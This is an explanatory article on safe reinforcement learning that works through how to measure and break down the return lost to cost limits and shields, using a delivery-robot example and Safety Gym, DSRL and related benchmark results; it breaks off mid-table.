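# Measuring how much performance safety mechanisms cost reinforcement learning agents, and judging whether the loss is acceptable

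## Background: reward, safety limits and shields

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour with higher scores. It suits tasks where good behaviour is easier to score than to describe, and engineers have used it to play board games, control robots and cool data centres.

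Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, which is a problem when errors can hurt someone or break something. The subfield of safe reinforcement learning addresses this by adding a safety mechanism to the agent, which can be a constraint in training, a penalty, or a component that blocks certain actions. The mechanism usually changes the agent's task score, and any drop is the performance loss. To measure that loss, researchers must first define the task score and what counts as safe.

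### How an agent learns

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for a robot, roughly its sensor readings) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward. The policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. It is now usually a neural network, and the agent learns by adjusting the network's weights. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one attempt from start to finish. Theorists usually discount it, multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t for some γ just below 1, while benchmark results are often undiscounted sums. Because chance affects every episode, the quantity of interest is the expected return, J_r(π).

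*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks. In its Goal task, a robot earns reward for moving closer to a marked spot and a bonus for reaching it, after which the spot moves elsewhere. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. The floor has hazard zones, but entering them does not affect the reward, so an agent that learns from reward alone has no reason to avoid them.

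Three reward-only learning algorithms are frequent points of comparison. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, which improves the policy in steps and caps how far each step may shift the action probabilities. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which clips the training objective so that large shifts bring no extra gain. According to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), the clip approximates TRPO's cap without the heavier second-order computation. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced SAC, which reuses stored experience and maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

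### Reward and cost kept apart

The standard way to bring safety in is to add a second signal, the cost, which counts or weighs unsafe events. In Safety Gym the cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. A constrained Markov decision process is the resulting problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d$$

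Here *d* is the cost limit, which a person chooses. Ray and colleagues set it to 25, which permits unsafe contact on an average of 2.5% of steps. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit. The formalism goes back to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that linear programming finds the best policy for small problems with known dynamics, and that this policy sometimes has to choose randomly between actions.

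Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The short route gives a return of 10 but takes the robot through a hazard zone for 50 steps, while the long route gives a return of 4 and avoids the zone. With no safety limit, the robot always takes the short route. If the limit is an average of *d* = 25 hazard steps per episode, the robot does best by choosing each route with probability 0.5 at the start of each episode. It then spends an average of 25 steps in the hazard zone and has an expected return of 7, a performance loss of 3.

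Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unsafe step would remove the need for a second signal, but Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out, before training, which penalty produces the level of safety they want. In the toy case, a penalty below 0.12 per unsafe step makes the robot always take the short route, with 50 unsafe steps, while a higher one makes it always take the long route, with a return of 4. At exactly 0.12 the two routes tie, so no fixed penalty makes the coin flip better than every other choice.

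Real tasks are less stark, but sometimes only slightly. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a safe region narrower than the circle. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred a very high safety cost, while with a coefficient of 5 it kept the cost low but never learned to earn any reward.

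Ray and colleagues also argued that a fixed penalty, even one that eventually produces a safe policy, does not keep the agent safe while it is still learning. They expected prohibitions to transfer between tasks better than instructions, because a cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is assembling, but they did not test this.

Their most useful argument for measuring performance loss is that safety requirements generally saturate. Past some point, which the limit *d* marks, reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which treats return and cost as two goals to trade against each other, has no standard equivalent of this limit. Under a limit of 25, an agent that finishes with a cost of 5 gets no credit for the unused 20, and any return it gave up to get there was probably wasted. The argument fits wear, heat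 or minor scrapes better than injuries to people, where it is hard to name a number above zero at which further reductions stop mattering.

Critics of the constrained approach reply that it only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to write the cost function, and a badly written one produces an unsafe agent just as a badly written reward does. Ray and colleagues answer that techniques for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. That is fair, but it doesn't fix a bad cost signal that is already in use. How safe an agent is when it stays under the limit depends on how well the signal tracks harm.

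### Three families of safety mechanism

Penalties are the oldest family, and the Lagrangian method is the version in common use. It keeps the penalty but adjusts its size during training. The agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, and after each round the algorithm updates the weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big)$$

where α is a step size. The weight rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under, and Kushwaha and colleagues liken it to a price on violations. PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with this adjustable price attached, and TRPO-Lagrangian does the same with TRPO. The weakness is timing, since the method promises a policy within the limit only once training has converged. In the circle-running task Achiam and colleagues saw a Lagrangian agent stay roughly within its limit until about iteration 350,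 when it learned to run and its cost spiked before λ could catch up. Starting λ at 1,000 in simpler tasks did keep the agent within the limit, but it could also cut return substantially. Some of the loss under a Lagrangian method may therefore come from the path λ took, and not from the safety requirement.

Constrained policy updates build the limit into every training step. CPO (constrained policy optimization), from the same paper by Achiam and colleagues, is TRPO with a second cap: each update must also keep the predicted cost at or below *d*. If the policy has drifted so far over the limit that no small step would bring it back, CPO ignores reward for that step and only reduces cost. The method comes with a guarantee on the policy after each update,

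$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where δ is the cap on the size of the step and ε measures how much, in the worst state, the new policy's choice of action changes expected future cost. The bound is loose. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 the added term is about 1,400 times ε, and in practice CPO overshot its limit on nearly every Safety Gym task. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split the update in two, first improving reward and then projecting the policy back onto the set that meets the constraint. On their control tasks this averaged more than 3.5 times less violation and around 15% more reward than earlier methods.

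A shield sits between the agent and its environment and does not change the learning algorithm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield before training from a coarse model of how the environment responds and a safety rule in temporal logic (a formal language for rules about what must always or never happen). The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or lets the agent choose and replaces only unsafe choices. It must keep the agent out of every state from which a violation is unavoidable. For example, a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) guarantees that agent and shield together never violate the rule. This guarantee is much stronger than any the other two families offer, but it depends on the model. Because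 the model is coarse, it has to err towards caution, so a shield may also block harmless actions. A shield that blocks few of them is called permissive.

### What the limit forbids

The performance loss depends on which definition of "safe" the designer imposes. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven formulations. The differences that matter most for measuring performance loss are between a limit on expected cost, a limit on the probability of failure, and a ban on any failure. The delivery robot's performance loss is different under each of these.

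| Requirement | Best policy | Expected return | Performance loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always the short route | 10 | 0 |
| Expected cost at most 25 | Short route in half of episodes | 7 | 3 |
| Probability of any unsafe step at most 10% | Short route in one episode in ten | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| No unsafe step, ever | Always the long route | 4 | 6 |

The robot and the routes are the same in every row, but the loss ranges from zero to 60% of the unconstrained return. A limit on expected cost also allows individual episodes to exceed the limit. The coin-flipping robot meets a limit of 25 on average, but incurs a cost of 50 in half of its episodes. That may be acceptable for motor wear, but it is a strange standard for collisions, so some researchers instead limit a risk measure, such as the average cost over the worst few per cent of episodes.

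Limits on the probability of failure suit events that end the episode or destroy the machine. Kushwaha and colleagues give spacecraft landings, falls by legged robots and blackouts as examples. Algorithms find such limits hard to handle directly, so a common workaround is to cap the expected number of unsafe steps instead. This also caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, which is never more than that expected number. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation, and it can be very conservative. To keep the robot's failure probability under 10% this way, the designer would cap its expected number of unsafe steps at 0.1. Each use of the short route adds 50 unsafe steps, so the robot could take it only once in 500 episodes, for a return of 4.012, where the 10% limit itself would allow 4.6. If failure can happen only once per episode, the two limits are equivalent,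 because the expected count and the probability are equal.

A ban applies at every step and allows no averaging. Typical cases are torque limits on a robot arm, maximum drug doses and voltage bounds on a power grid, and designers often enforce them with shields or similar filters. Wachi and colleagues note that such strict requirements usually lower the reward an agent achieves. Any policy that satisfies a ban also satisfies looser limits on the same events, so tightening the requirement can never raise the best achievable return. A trained agent may still earn more under the stricter requirement, since training often stops short of the best policy.

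Algorithms also differ in when they try to meet the requirement. Many aim to meet it only after training. Others try to meet it from the first step, which Kushwaha and colleagues say typically requires extra assumptions, such as well-behaved dynamics or a safe policy to start from.

### A ceiling on cost and a floor on return

Meeting the cost limit *d* shows that an agent is safe enough to run, but not that it is worth running. Where the hazards don't move, a robot that never leaves its starting point has a cost of zero and passes any limit. It would even outrank an active robot slightly over the limit, since Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that keeps it. Judging whether an agent is worth running requires a performance floor, the lowest return or success rate that the people responsible will accept with the safety mechanism in place.

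The constrained formula includes a safety limit but no minimum return, so its solution is the best policy within the limit, however poor that policy is. Suppose the delivery robot's owner needs an average return of at least 5. The best policy under the limit of 25 on expected cost comfortably exceeds that, but no policy under the 10% limit on failure probability reaches it. More training won't help with the 10% limit. The owner has to accept a lower return, allow a higher failure probability, or find the robot a better route.

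## Choosing a reference policy and splitting the loss into its causes

Performance loss is the return of a stated reference policy minus the return of the agent with its safety mechanism. Depending on the reference, the same agent can show a large loss, a small loss or a gain. An engineer also can't tell from the total alone whether to train for longer, replace the mechanism or question the safety limit.

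A new version of the delivery robot example shows both problems. The short route has a return of 10 and a 0.1 chance of a collision, while the long route has a return of 6 and no chance of one. A collision doesn't change the reward, and each trip has at most one collision. The owner sets a limit of 0.05 expected collisions per trip and adds a shield, and the trained robot then averages a return of 5.4.

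### Which reference for which question

| Reference | Its return | Robot's loss | What the comparison is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained optimum | 10 | 4.6 | Finding all the return given up |
| Unconstrained baseline that learned poorly | 7 | 1.6 | Seeing what the mechanism did to one training run |
| Best safe policy | 8 | 2.6 | Finding what is still recoverable within the limit |
| Controller now in use | 5 | −0.4 | Deciding whether to replace it |
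| Human driver who keeps within the limit | 7.5 | 2.1 | Deciding whether the robot can take over the job |

Researchers mostly use the unconstrained baseline, an agent trained on the same task with no safety mechanism, as the reference policy. Measuring how much return safety requires an agent to give up takes the unconstrained optimum, the highest return any policy can reach, and a trained baseline gives only a lower bound on it. The measured loss therefore shrinks by however much the baseline falls short of the optimum, which is why it drops from 4.6 to 1.6 in the table. Readers tend to mistake this smaller figure for the return that safety requires the agent to give up.

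Published baselines fall short of the optimum. Ray and colleagues scaled returns so that their unconstrained PPO agents scored 1, and on that scale their unconstrained TRPO agents averaged 1.094. Using TRPO as the baseline instead would add 0.094 to every other agent's loss. In *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023), another method significantly improved on PPO in two Safety Gym box-pushing tasks with the safety limit removed. In *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) say that unconstrained PPO gives only "a rough sense" of the return available when safety is ignored.

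A shielded agent outscoring its unshielded baseline is a warning sign that the baseline falls short of the unconstrained optimum. An unconstrained agent could always copy the shielded one, so the best unconstrained return is at least as high as the shielded agent's. In the largest domains of *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), the figure for positive rewards after training was 95% with a shield and 40% without. The shield evidently helped the agents learn, but the comparison doesn't measure how much return the safety rule takes away.

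A flat learning curve doesn't rule the problem out. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, trained SAC agents to drive a simulated car around a circle inside a square wall. An agent with one of their shields ended with a significantly higher return than the agent without a shield, although both curves had levelled off. (The unshielded agent's episodes ended whenever it crossed the wall, so it wasn't entirely free of safety pressure. But a policy that never crosses the wall earns the same under either rule, so the unshielded agent could still have matched the shielded one.)

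The best safe policy is the right reference for someone who has accepted the safety limit and wants to know how much better an agent could do within it. That policy is hard to find, however. When no failures are allowed, Oh and colleagues call the best safe policy an oracle that no practical algorithm can realise. Comparing an agent with the best safe policy also leaves out any performance lost because of the limit itself.

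An operator deciding whether to replace an existing system should compare the agent with that system. A poor controller makes almost any agent look good, as in the table, while an unsafe one makes a safe agent look worse than it is. If the current controller took the short route on three trips in four, it would return 9 with 0.075 expected collisions. The robot would show a loss of 3.6, although no policy within the limit could return more than 8. According to *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Policies* (2020), engineers can often build controllers from physics or hand-written rules, but these may ignore the safety constraints. Anyone using one as a reference should measure its safety violations as well as its return.

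A skilled person is a natural reference when the agent will take over a person's work. But people's senses and reaction times differ from the agent's, and people often leave more margin than the safety limit requires. A robot that performs as well as a cautious driver may therefore still perform well below what the limit allows. If it performs worse than the driver, it may simply have worse sensors.

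### Three parts of the loss

Measured from the unconstrained optimum, the loss splits into three differences:

$$
\underbrace{J_r(\pi^{*})-J_r(\hat\pi)}_{\text{total loss}}
=\underbrace{J_r(\pi^{*})-J_r(\pi_{\text{safe}})}_{\text{price of the requirement}}
+\underbrace{J_r(\pi_{\text{safe}})-J_r(\pi_{\text{mech}})}_{\text{restrictiveness}}
+\underbrace{J_r(\pi_{\text{mech}})-J_r(\hat\pi)}_{\text{learning shortfall}}
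$$

Here π\* is the best policy without constraints, π_safe is the best safe policy, π_mech is the best policy the mechanism allows, and π̂ is the trained agent's policy. The equation always holds because the middle returns cancel, and it is useful because each difference has its own cause.

For the delivery robot, let *x* be the share of trips on the short route. The expected return is 6 + 4*x* and the expected number of collisions is 0.1*x*. The collision limit of 0.05 caps *x* at one half, so the best safe policy uses each route for half the trips and has an expected return of 8. Always taking the short route has an expected return of 10, so the safety requirement lowers the expected return by 2.

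The shield checks each action separately and bans any with a collision risk above 0.05. The short route carries a risk of 0.1, so the shield bans it on every trip, including the half on which the limit would have permitted it. Only the long route remains, with a return of 6, so the shield's restrictiveness accounts for another 2 of the loss. The trained robot gets 5.4 instead of 6, perhaps because it corners too slowly, so the learning shortfall is 0.6.

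So the loss of 4.6 consists of 2, 2 and 0.6. The safety limit accounts for less than half of it, and extra training under this shield could recover at most 0.6.

The split depends on which policies count as candidates. An owner might reasonably refuse to let a coin toss decide which trips carry the collision risk. If randomised policies are excluded, the best safe policy is to take the long route. The loss attributed to the requirement then rises to 4 and the shield's restrictiveness falls to zero, while the total loss stays the same.

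Methods that build the limit into training don't block particular actions, so we need a convention for which policies they allow. If a Lagrangian method aims at exactly the required limit, the best policy it allows is the best safe policy, so its restrictiveness is zero and any loss beyond the price is learning shortfall. A fixed penalty again commits the robot to a single route, so its restrictiveness is 2 if the penalty is high enough to favour the long route and −2 if it isn't.

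### When restrictiveness is negative

If a mechanism allows only safe policies, restrictiveness can't be negative, because the best policy it allows can't beat the best safe policy. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves this for the case where a limit on cumulative cost replaces a limit on failure probability. The same substitution lowered the return of the delivery robot described earlier by 0.588, all of it due to restrictiveness.

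A mechanism that lets violations through can allow policies that perform better than any safe policy. If the shield's threshold were 0.15 instead of 0.05, it would permit the short route on every trip. Its restrictiveness would then be 8 − 10 = −2, which exactly offsets the loss of 2 caused by the safety requirement itself. A robot that learned perfectly under this shield would show no performance loss but would have twice the permitted number of collisions.

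Even the stricter threshold of 0.05 can allow too much risk, because risks accumulate. A robot that makes ten separate moves, each with a 0.04 chance of collision, passes the check every time but still has about a 34% chance of at least one collision. A fixed threshold per action is therefore too strict for a task with one risky decision and too lax for a task with many small risks. *RECREG* (2026) addresses this by giving each step a risk budget and keeping the sum of the budgets within the total permitted risk.

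Errors in estimating risk create a similar leak. The shield in *ProSh* (2025) relies on a learned estimate of future cost. If that estimate is never wrong by more than Δ, a starting allowance of *d* + 2Δ is enough for some shielded policy to match or beat the best safe policy. But the cost may then be as high as

$$d+2\Delta+\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}$$

where γ_c is the discount applied to cost. At γ_c = 0.99, an error of only 0.001 permits an overshoot of up to 0.102. An engineer can start with an allowance below *d* instead, which protects the agent during training but shuts out some safe policies.

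A performance loss is therefore hard to interpret without the agent's safety cost. In the Safety Gym results of Ray and colleagues, CPO kept 78% of unconstrained PPO's return, while PPO-Lagrangian kept 24%. But the amount by which CPO's cost exceeded the limit was 59% of PPO's, compared with less than 3% for PPO-Lagrangian. Probably no safe agent could have earned all of CPO's extra return.

### Estimating each part

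In small problems with known dynamics, an engineer can compute every part except the shortfall exactly, and then get the shortfall by running the agent. The tool is the linear program that Kushwaha and colleagues describe, in which the unknown *x*(*s*,*a*) is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*:

$$
\max_{x\ge 0}\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
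\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d,
$$
$$
\sum_a x(s,a)=\rho(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s
$$

ρ is the probability of starting in each state, and *P* is the probability of each transition. The second constraint requires visits to each state to equal arrivals there. Solving the program without the cost limit gives the unconstrained optimum, and solving it with the limit gives the best safe policy. For a shield that bans particular actions, the engineer deletes those actions and solves the program again without the cost limit, because keeping the limit would hide any violations the shield allows.

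*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) studies problems small enough that the loss can be split this way. In one, a robot crosses a grid on as little fuel as possible while a janitor wanders at random, and the chance of a collision must stay below 10%. The best safe policy used 88.6 units of fuel, and no policy, safe or not, could use less than 84, so the safety requirement added at most 4.6 units. The first set of permitted actions the researchers computed already contained a policy that used 88.6 units, so none of the loss came from the set being more restrictive than the requirement.

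The second robot had to explore a grid without going too far between successful radio contacts. The best safe policy used 54.5 units of energy, while the best policy found in the first permitted set used 113.3 and the best found in the third used 57.3. Restrictiveness, the extra energy used compared with the best safe policy, therefore fell from 58.8 units to 2.8, even though the safety rule stayed the same.

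When the dynamics are unknown, a shield built with full knowledge of them can still be used for comparison in simulation. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) built shields from between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state, and made them safe for every model consistent with the samples. With few samples, the agents stayed well within the safety requirement but earned lower returns. In one version of Pacman, no valid shield could be built from the smallest samples. With many samples, returns came close to those under a shield that used the true dynamics. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often gave high returns, but frequently missed the safety requirement at small and moderate sample sizes.

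These were all trained PPO agents, so subtracting one return from another isolates restrictiveness only if their learning shortfalls were about equal. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove an upper bound that doesn't depend on training. When the set of possible dynamics is given, the gap between the best safe policy and the best policy under the shield is at most

$$2B\,\frac{e}{e+m}$$

where no return exceeds *B* in size, *e* is the shield's largest overestimate of the lowest achievable failure probability, and *m* is the margin between the permitted failure probability and the shield's estimate at the start. With *B* = 10, *e* = 0.01 and *m* = 0.04, the bound is 4. That is too loose to use as an estimate, but it shows where to expect trouble: when the limit is barely achievable, *m* is close to zero and even a small error can make the shield very restrictive. For learned models, a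 further term covers the mismatch between the model and reality.

Long training runs reveal learning shortfall. On a navigation task, Oh and colleagues found that CPO scored far below their shielded agents after 100,000 steps, and matched them when they let it run until it converged. The early gap came from slow learning. Better settings can have the same effect as more steps. Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clip setting from 0.3 to 0.1 on a box-pushing task, and the returns of three safe methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81. They changed nothing in the safety mechanisms, so roughly 50 points of the original loss look like learning shortfall. (They report that cost stayed near the limit across most settings for two of the three methods, so a rise in violations is an unlikely explanation for those two.)

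The return of a strong safe demonstrator, human or otherwise, is a lower bound on the best safe return. The human driver in the table returns 7.5 within the limit, so at least 2.1 of the robot's loss can't come from the safety requirement itself. We can conclude this without knowing the unconstrained optimum. If the same driver still returns 6 with the shield switched on, at least 0.6 of the loss must be learning shortfall.

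It also helps to check whether the unconstrained baseline already stays within the cost limit. On the easiest level of *CRAX*, unconstrained PPO did so on two of eight tasks, and on one it had the highest return of any safe agent. Where a well-trained baseline is already safe, the safety requirement probably sacrifices almost no performance. But a baseline may also be safe because it never learned to do much.

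### What large tasks leave mixed together

In a large task, nobody can compute the unconstrained optimum, the best safe policy or the best policy that the mechanism allows. Engineers can measure only trained agents, each of which falls short of its optimum by an unknown amount. The difference between the best trained baseline and the best trained safe agent can therefore overstate or understate the true performance loss.

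Restrictiveness and learning shortfall are even harder to separate, because a shield changes the experience the agent learns from. It may block harmless actions but also speed up learning by keeping the agent away from dead ends. The two effects then partly cancel in the final return.

Controlled changes can still identify the causes of some of the loss. If an engineer keeps the mechanism fixed and improves the training, any performance gained at equal safety had been lost to learning shortfall. If the engineer keeps the training fixed and swaps in a more permissive shield that is equally safe, a gain points to restrictiveness, although the new shield may also be easier to learn under. The remainder is unexplained loss, and attributing it to safety itself would be a guess. Noise will often hide small parts of the loss. Tomilin and colleagues found that with five seeds, the 95% confidence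 interval on a final score extended about 22% of the mean to either side.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

No algorithm can reduce the loss caused by the requirement itself. The owner can reduce it by relaxing the limit. For the delivery robot, allowing an extra 0.01 expected collisions adds 0.4 to the return (the slope of its trade-off curve). Changing the task is often better. A sensor that halved the collision risk on the short route would make that route acceptable on every trip and eliminate the loss.

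Loss caused by restrictiveness calls for a better mechanism. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gives each state a risk allowance, the highest permitted probability of failure from there on. At each step, the agent chooses probabilities for its actions and an allowance for each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if the average next allowance is no higher than the current one and no state's allowance is below the lowest risk achievable from it. The delivery robot would start with an allowance of 0.05. It could assign 0.1 to the short route and 0 to the long one and take each with probability one half, because the average is 0.05. Its best return under this shield is 8, which eliminates the loss from restrictiveness.

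They prove that the best policy under such a shield is always the best safe policy if the risk values are exact. However, the shield requires knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics, and it gives the agent more states and actions to learn about. In two bridge-crossing tasks, their shielded PPO agent learned significantly more slowly than plain PPO, so when training is short, the remedy may replace some restrictiveness with learning shortfall.

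If the shield is restrictive because its model is poor, more data helps. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield continually as the agent gathers experience, but the agent may have to try actions the shield currently blocks, which is a safety risk. Oh and colleagues, who prove that a perfect shield has no restrictiveness, advise training and running the agent with the most permissive shield available. If restrictiveness is negative, the engineer should tighten the mechanism and expect the measured loss to rise.

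Learning shortfall calls for longer training, better tuning or a different algorithm. In the same gridworld and Pacman experiments that tested the risk-allowance shield, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian seemed to learn the constraint but failed to earn good returns on every task, possibly because they converge slowly when the requirement is very strict. Relaxing the limit for such an agent would reduce safety to make up for poor training. Tomilin and colleagues found that return depended strongly on ordinary learning settings and much less on safety-specific ones, so it makes sense to tune the ordinary settings first.

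## Expressing the loss as a number

The losses so far have been in units of reward, which differ from task to task. A loss of 5 is severe for a robot whose best possible return is 8 but hardly matters for a simulated runner that scores 6,000. To compare or average results across tasks, researchers divide by a reference value. The most common measure is retained return, the agent's return as a fraction of the unconstrained baseline's. Benchmarks differ in what they divide by, and even more in how they scale cost.

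### Four scales for one agent

Ray and colleagues divide by the final scores of unconstrained PPO in the same environment, marked *E* here:

$$
\bar J_r=\frac{J_r}{J_r^{E}},\qquad
\bar M_c=\frac{\max(0,\,J_c-d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\,J_c^{E}-d)},\qquad
\bar\rho_c=\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{E}}
$$

The first score is the retained return. The second is the violation, which is 0 for any agent within the limit and 1 for an agent that exceeds it by as much as PPO does. The third uses the cost rate ρ_c, the total cost of a training run divided by its number of steps. All three work only if PPO's own scores are positive, and the violation also works only if PPO is clearly unsafe. If PPO meets the limit, the denominator is ε = 10⁻⁶, so an agent that exceeds the limit by one unsafe step per episode gets a violation of one million.

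*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to Safety Gym with more robots and tasks, still divides return by PPO's return but divides cost by the limit *d*. A cost score of 1 then means that the agent is exactly at its limit, regardless of PPO's cost.

DSRL is a benchmark for offline learning, where the agent learns from recorded episodes and never tries anything out during training. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, scale its returns between the lowest and highest found for the task:

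$$
R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R_\pi-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}},\qquad
C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C_\pi+\epsilon}{\kappa+\epsilon}
$$

Here κ is the cost limit, and the small constant ϵ keeps the fraction defined when the limit is zero. The formula multiplies the return score by 100, but the paper prints the score as a fraction. The top of the scale may come from a lucky or unsafe episode, while the agent's figure is an average over episodes, so even the best safe policy may well score below 1.

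*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), another suite of simulated robots, divides each method's return, cost and cost rate by TRPO's, and caps the return score at 1. It sets the cost limit to zero for every safe method.

Suppose a robot finishes training with a return of 12 and a cost of 30, where the cost limit is 25. On the same task, PPO gets a return of 20 and a cost of 75, and TRPO gets a return of 24 and a cost of 100. Recorded returns range from −10 to 30.

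| Scale | Return score | Cost score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | 12/20 = 0.60 | 5/50 = 0.10 |
| Safety-Gymnasium | 12/20 = 0.60 | 30/25 = 1.20 |
| DSRL | 22/40 = 0.55 | 30/25 = 1.20 |
| GUARD | 12/24 = 0.50 | 30/100 = 0.30 |

The return scores are fairly close, but the cost scores are not. A score of 1.20 makes it obvious that the robot exceeds its limit by a fifth. A score of 0.10 looks like near-compliance, and 0.30 looks like a success because it means 70% less cost than TRPO.

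The return scores also depend on where zero lies. If the designer adds a bonus of 0.01 to every step of a 1,000-step episode, every return rises by 10. The differences between policies stay the same, and the robot still earns 8 less than PPO, but its retained return rises from 0.60 to 0.73. The DSRL score stays at 0.55 because both ends of its scale also rise by 10. A ratio of returns is therefore meaningful only if a return of zero corresponds to no useful work. The weakness of DSRL's scale is that a robot that stands still and earns nothing would score 0.25 here.

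Changing the baseline can raise an agent's score on one task and lower it on another. In Ray and colleagues' results, TRPO averaged 1.44 times PPO's return on tasks with the simple Point robot, but only 0.69 times on tasks with the four-legged Doggo. GUARD's cap can also hide weak baselines. If the robot in the table earned 26, it would beat both baselines, a sign that neither had learned the task well, but its GUARD score would be exactly 1.

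Liu and colleagues test each method at three cost limits and average the scores. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the same protocol, with limits of 20, 40 and 80 on one group of tasks. An agent that ignores the limit and always has a cost of 30 would score 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which average 0.875. The benchmark would class it as safe, although it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses a single limit for each group of tasks, either 10 or 5. This avoids the problem, but its cost scores cannot be compared with the averaged ones.

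### Ranking agents, and counting cost during training

Ray and colleagues keep return and cost separate when they rank agents. They place every agent that meets the cost limit above every agent that breaks it. Between two agents that meet the limit, compared after equal amounts of training, one ranks higher only if it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other. This leaves many pairs unranked. On average over Safety Gym, TRPO-Lagrangian retained more return than PPO-Lagrangian (33% against 24%) but had a slightly higher cost rate, so neither outranks the other.

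Ranking agents first by whether they meet the cost limit makes sense when the limit is a real requirement, but a tiny difference in cost can then decide the ranking. With a limit of 25, an agent with a measured cost of 25.1 ranks below every agent at 24.9, even if the difference is noise. For averages over many environments, Ray and colleagues relax this rule by accepting violations that are within noise of zero.

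The Safety Gym paper calls its choice of cost rate potentially controversial and gives several reasons for it. A lower cost rate means that fewer unsafe things happened. Unlike total cost, it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, although a very long run can dilute a bad start. It's also easy to check against the limit, because in Safety Gym a cost rate of at most 0.025 means that the average training episode met the limit.

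They concede that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one. A more serious problem is that the cost rate keeps falling as an agent drops further below its limit, even though they had argued for limits on the grounds that such reductions eventually stop mattering. They answer that equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk, so a measure of training safety should count all cost. Tomilin and colleagues instead add up only the cost above the limit, so an agent that never exceeds it scores zero.

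Which measure is better depends on where training happens. Ray and colleagues expected more training to move into the real world, where every unsafe step counts. If all training happens in a simulator, crashes during training harm nobody, and the cost of the finished policy matters far more than either measure.

### Cost saved per unit of return lost

It is tempting to merge return and cost into one figure. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, do so with a trade-off ratio:

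$$
\rho=\frac{\text{percentage drop in cost}}{\text{percentage drop in return}}
$$

They measured both drops from an unconstrained SAC agent. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, has to infer what is unsafe from a person's behaviour because it receives rewards but no cost signal. For each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, they recorded 40 demonstrations by a person using a keyboard. They compared SafeQIL with two settings of ICRL, which infers a constraint from the demonstrations and then trains under it; VICRL, a variant that estimates a range of plausible constraints; and SAC-GAIL, which mainly imitates the demonstrations. They trained each method with three seeds, then ran 40 test episodes.

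| Task | Agent | Return | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle2 | SAC (baseline) | 58.81 | 392.20 | – |
| PointCircle2 | ICRL, setting 2 | 28.36 | 177.88 | 1.06 |
| PointCircle2 | ICRL, setting 7 | 8.21 | 34.07 | 1.06 |
| PointCircle2 | VICRL | 26.29 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC (baseline) | 27.47 | 49.15 | – |
| PointGoal1 | SafeQIL | 5.27 | 34.22 | 0.38 |
| PointGoal1 | Human | 11.39 | 0.00 | not given |

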